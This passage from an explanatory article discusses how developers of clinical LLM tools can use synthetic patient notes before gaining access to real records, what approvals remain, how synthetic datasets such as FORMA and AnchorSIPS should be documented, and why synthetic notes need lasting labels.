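Some teams can skip the synthetic stage. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes work at Imperial College London on a similar tool inside a secure data environment, a closed computer system where approved researchers can work on patients' records but can't remove them. Imperial researchers also tested a tool on 1,294 real hospital stays, half of them with an AI-written draft, according to the university's *Could AI improve discharge summaries?* Synthetic notes are most useful to teams that don't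 have this kind of access or are still waiting for it.

### A staged route to real notes

A team without access could work in four stages:

1. Build the method on synthetic notes until it works.
2. Apply for access to real notes, using the working method to support the application.
3. Run the method on real notes inside the hospital or a secure research environment.
4. Test the finished version on recent local notes at each hospital before using it there.

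With a working method, the team can specify in its application which types of note it needs, what software will read them and what results will leave the building. It may find that it needs only ward-round notes instead of whole records. A prototype would also make it easier to answer the governance group's July 2025 questions about the type of AI and the human review.

In the third stage, the researchers run the software where the real notes are held and take away only the scores. They will probably have to fix problems that the synthetic notes didn't reveal. They should use one set of real notes for these fixes and keep another for the final score, because software adjusted to particular notes will score better on them than on new ones.

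The AI Airlock programme has a similar progression. According to an NHS description, developers in its virtual environment test on synthetic data or de-identified past records, while those in its real-world environment test in clinical settings, under supervision and without affecting patients' care.

#### How much time it saves

Suppose that a tool takes six months to build, access to real notes takes another six, and adapting the tool to those notes takes one. (These numbers are invented.) The total depends on when the team applies:

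| Order of work | Total |
|---|---|
| Wait for real notes, then build on them | 12 months |
| Build a prototype for two months, apply, and finish building while waiting | 9 months |
| Apply on the first day and build while waiting | 7 months |

Applying on the first day is quickest in theory, but the committee may send the application back for more detail because the method it describes wouldn't exist yet.

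Synthetic notes can save a team only the time it would have spent waiting for real ones. That wait is usually seven to ten weeks at Washington University, but synthetic notes could save far more time where access takes a year. They also help when an idea fails early, because the team can drop it without anyone having opened a patient's record.

#### Which approvals remain

The staged route changes when a team applies for approval to use real notes, but not which approvals it needs. The team still needs ethics approval or another proper basis for using the notes, a data protection assessment where the law requires one, and an agreement with whoever holds the records. If the tool counts as a medical device, it must also meet the rules for medical devices. NHS England registered its tool in Class I, the lowest-risk class, and a GP on the advisory group was particularly concerned about that choice.

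Permission to use a tool in a patient's care may not cover using the patient's notes to develop it. NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group* (2025) records that a member of the advisory group raised this issue in September 2025. Writing a discharge summary is part of direct care, for which the NHS can usually rely on implied consent. Using the same notes to validate a tool repeatedly may not be direct care, and patients may not expect it.

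According to NHS England, the group's earlier minutes said that this work was taking place under appropriate governance. The group removed that sentence at its October meeting because it planned to examine the question in more depth later. A developer who has built everything on synthetic notes will also face the question of whether governance is appropriate when they start using real notes.

### What a release should document

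Someone who downloads a set of synthetic notes usually can't tell from the text how its makers produced it. The documentation should therefore state:

- whether the makers used real records, and at which stage
- which model wrote the notes, and with what prompts
- who checked them, and how many they checked
- what privacy tests the makers ran, and what they found
- which patients, illnesses and kinds of note are missing
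- which uses the makers allow and forbid
- that the patients are fictional, in a label that stays with every note

Six researchers at the FDA proposed a standard form for such information. Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Scorecard for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting*, call it a card, and it isn't an FDA requirement. Besides a description of the data, it has scores for seven qualities:

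- congruence, or similarity to real data
- coverage, or variety
- constraint, meaning that the contents are medically possible
- completeness
- compliance with privacy and format rules
- comprehension, or how clearly the makers explain their method
- consistency across groups of patients and over time

They use several scores because a single score can hide a serious fault. For example, common measures of text quality count the words two texts share, so a summary can score well even if it adds leg swelling the patient never had. People who generate notes from scratch often have no real data for measuring congruence, and they should say so on the card rather than leave that score blank.

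FORMA, also released in 2026, is a useful comparison to AnchorSIPS and the card. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026) used 11 language models to write 16,500 short case descriptions of fictional people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In the fullest version, the model received a diagram of how one person's memories, beliefs and habits keep the disorder going, and had to include those links in the text. Neither FORMA nor AnchorSIPS consists of ordinary clinical notes, but both raise the same questions about documentation.

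| What to document | Scorecard | FORMA | AnchorSIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of real records | Origin of the data, and details of any real dataset used for comparison | "No real patients", but includes statements derived from patients' disclosures | No real transcripts |
| Model and prompts | Method of generation | Names the 11 models and publishes the prompts | Names GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote only the patients' words |
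| Human checks | Study design, reviewers' expertise and failures found | Two doctors rated 330 descriptions, and 100 clinicians gave 1,600 ratings | Three reviewers checked 15 decisions |
| Privacy | Privacy measures and scores | Relies on the absence of patient material | Relies on the absence of patient material |
| Known gaps | Biases and limitations | One theory of PTSD, English only | Simplified social backgrounds, artificial speech |
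| Uses | Intended use and licence | CC BY 4.0, with advice against some uses | CC BY-NC 4.0, research only, with a list of banned uses |
| Label on each item | No entry | Recommended | Not among the listed safeguards |

The first row matters most for privacy, and FORMA's paper is inconsistent about it. Its ethics section says that language models generated everything, including the symptom statements given to each fictional person. An appendix says that the 403 statements derive from what real patients in a clinical sample disclosed. The published examples, such as "Burnt smell" and "I am a weak person", are too general to identify anyone, so the practical risk looks small. But a reader deciding whether the data needs ethics review would reach a different conclusion from each section.

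The two releases also differ in how firmly they restrict use. Oren and colleagues consider their descriptions suitable for benchmarks and for training clinicians who know the cases are synthetic. They advise against using the descriptions to train decision-support models for patient care. However, their licence lets anyone use the data for any purpose with proper credit, so a company could ignore this advice without breaking the licence. The AnchorSIPS terms prohibit use in diagnosis, triage, treatment and services for patients. Oliveira and colleagues also state that any system developed with the data needs validation on real clinical data before clinical use. Makers who want to rule out a use should prohibit it in the terms, though they may never find out if somebody breaks them.

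Figures on how a dataset was reviewed are more informative than a phrase like "reviewed by experts". AnchorSIPS has 10,000 interviews, and reviewers checked 15 decisions from them. Pairs of reviewers gave the same rating only 57% of the time. Oliveira and colleagues deserve credit for publishing these figures, which show users how little of the dataset anyone has checked.

### When synthetic notes lose their labels

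Clinicians can't be relied on to spot synthetic text. The 100 clinicians who read FORMA's descriptions judged the fullest versions to be human-written 85% of the time, versus 22% for descriptions generated from basic personal details alone. They never attributed the fullest versions by GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro to AI, in roughly 50 ratings for each model. Readers who see no sign of AI have less reason to check whether a case is real, although human-written cases can also be fictional.

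Suppose a researcher copies 300 synthetic notes into a folder of real ones without their documentation. A colleague who counts cases of Addison's disease in that folder will get the wrong number. Another may use the folder as a test set of real notes, and a hospital could then accept a tool that was partly tested on synthetic ones. A synthetic note could also end up in a working record system, where staff might attach it to a real patient with the same name.

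Oren and colleagues recommend a prominent, lasting label on every description, saying that it is synthetic and does not represent a real individual. The second statement matters because "AI-generated" can also describe text about real patients, such as the output of the NHS discharge tool. A doctor who mistook such a record for a practice case might ignore a real allergy. The British Medical Association wants these records to be clearly identifiable too.

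The label should appear in the text of each note as well as in the file name and a separate data field, because people often copy only the text. Patient numbers from a range the health service never issues would be a further warning.

A visible label causes problems in some experiments. Clinicians can't judge realism fairly if every synthetic note is labelled, and a model might learn to recognise the label instead of the illness. Researchers can remove the label for the experiment, keep a code that links each note to its labelled original, and tell the participants afterwards.

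Anyone can also delete a label on purpose. If the dataset's makers keep a complete public copy, a hospital that has doubts about a note can search for it there, although the search may miss a reworded note.
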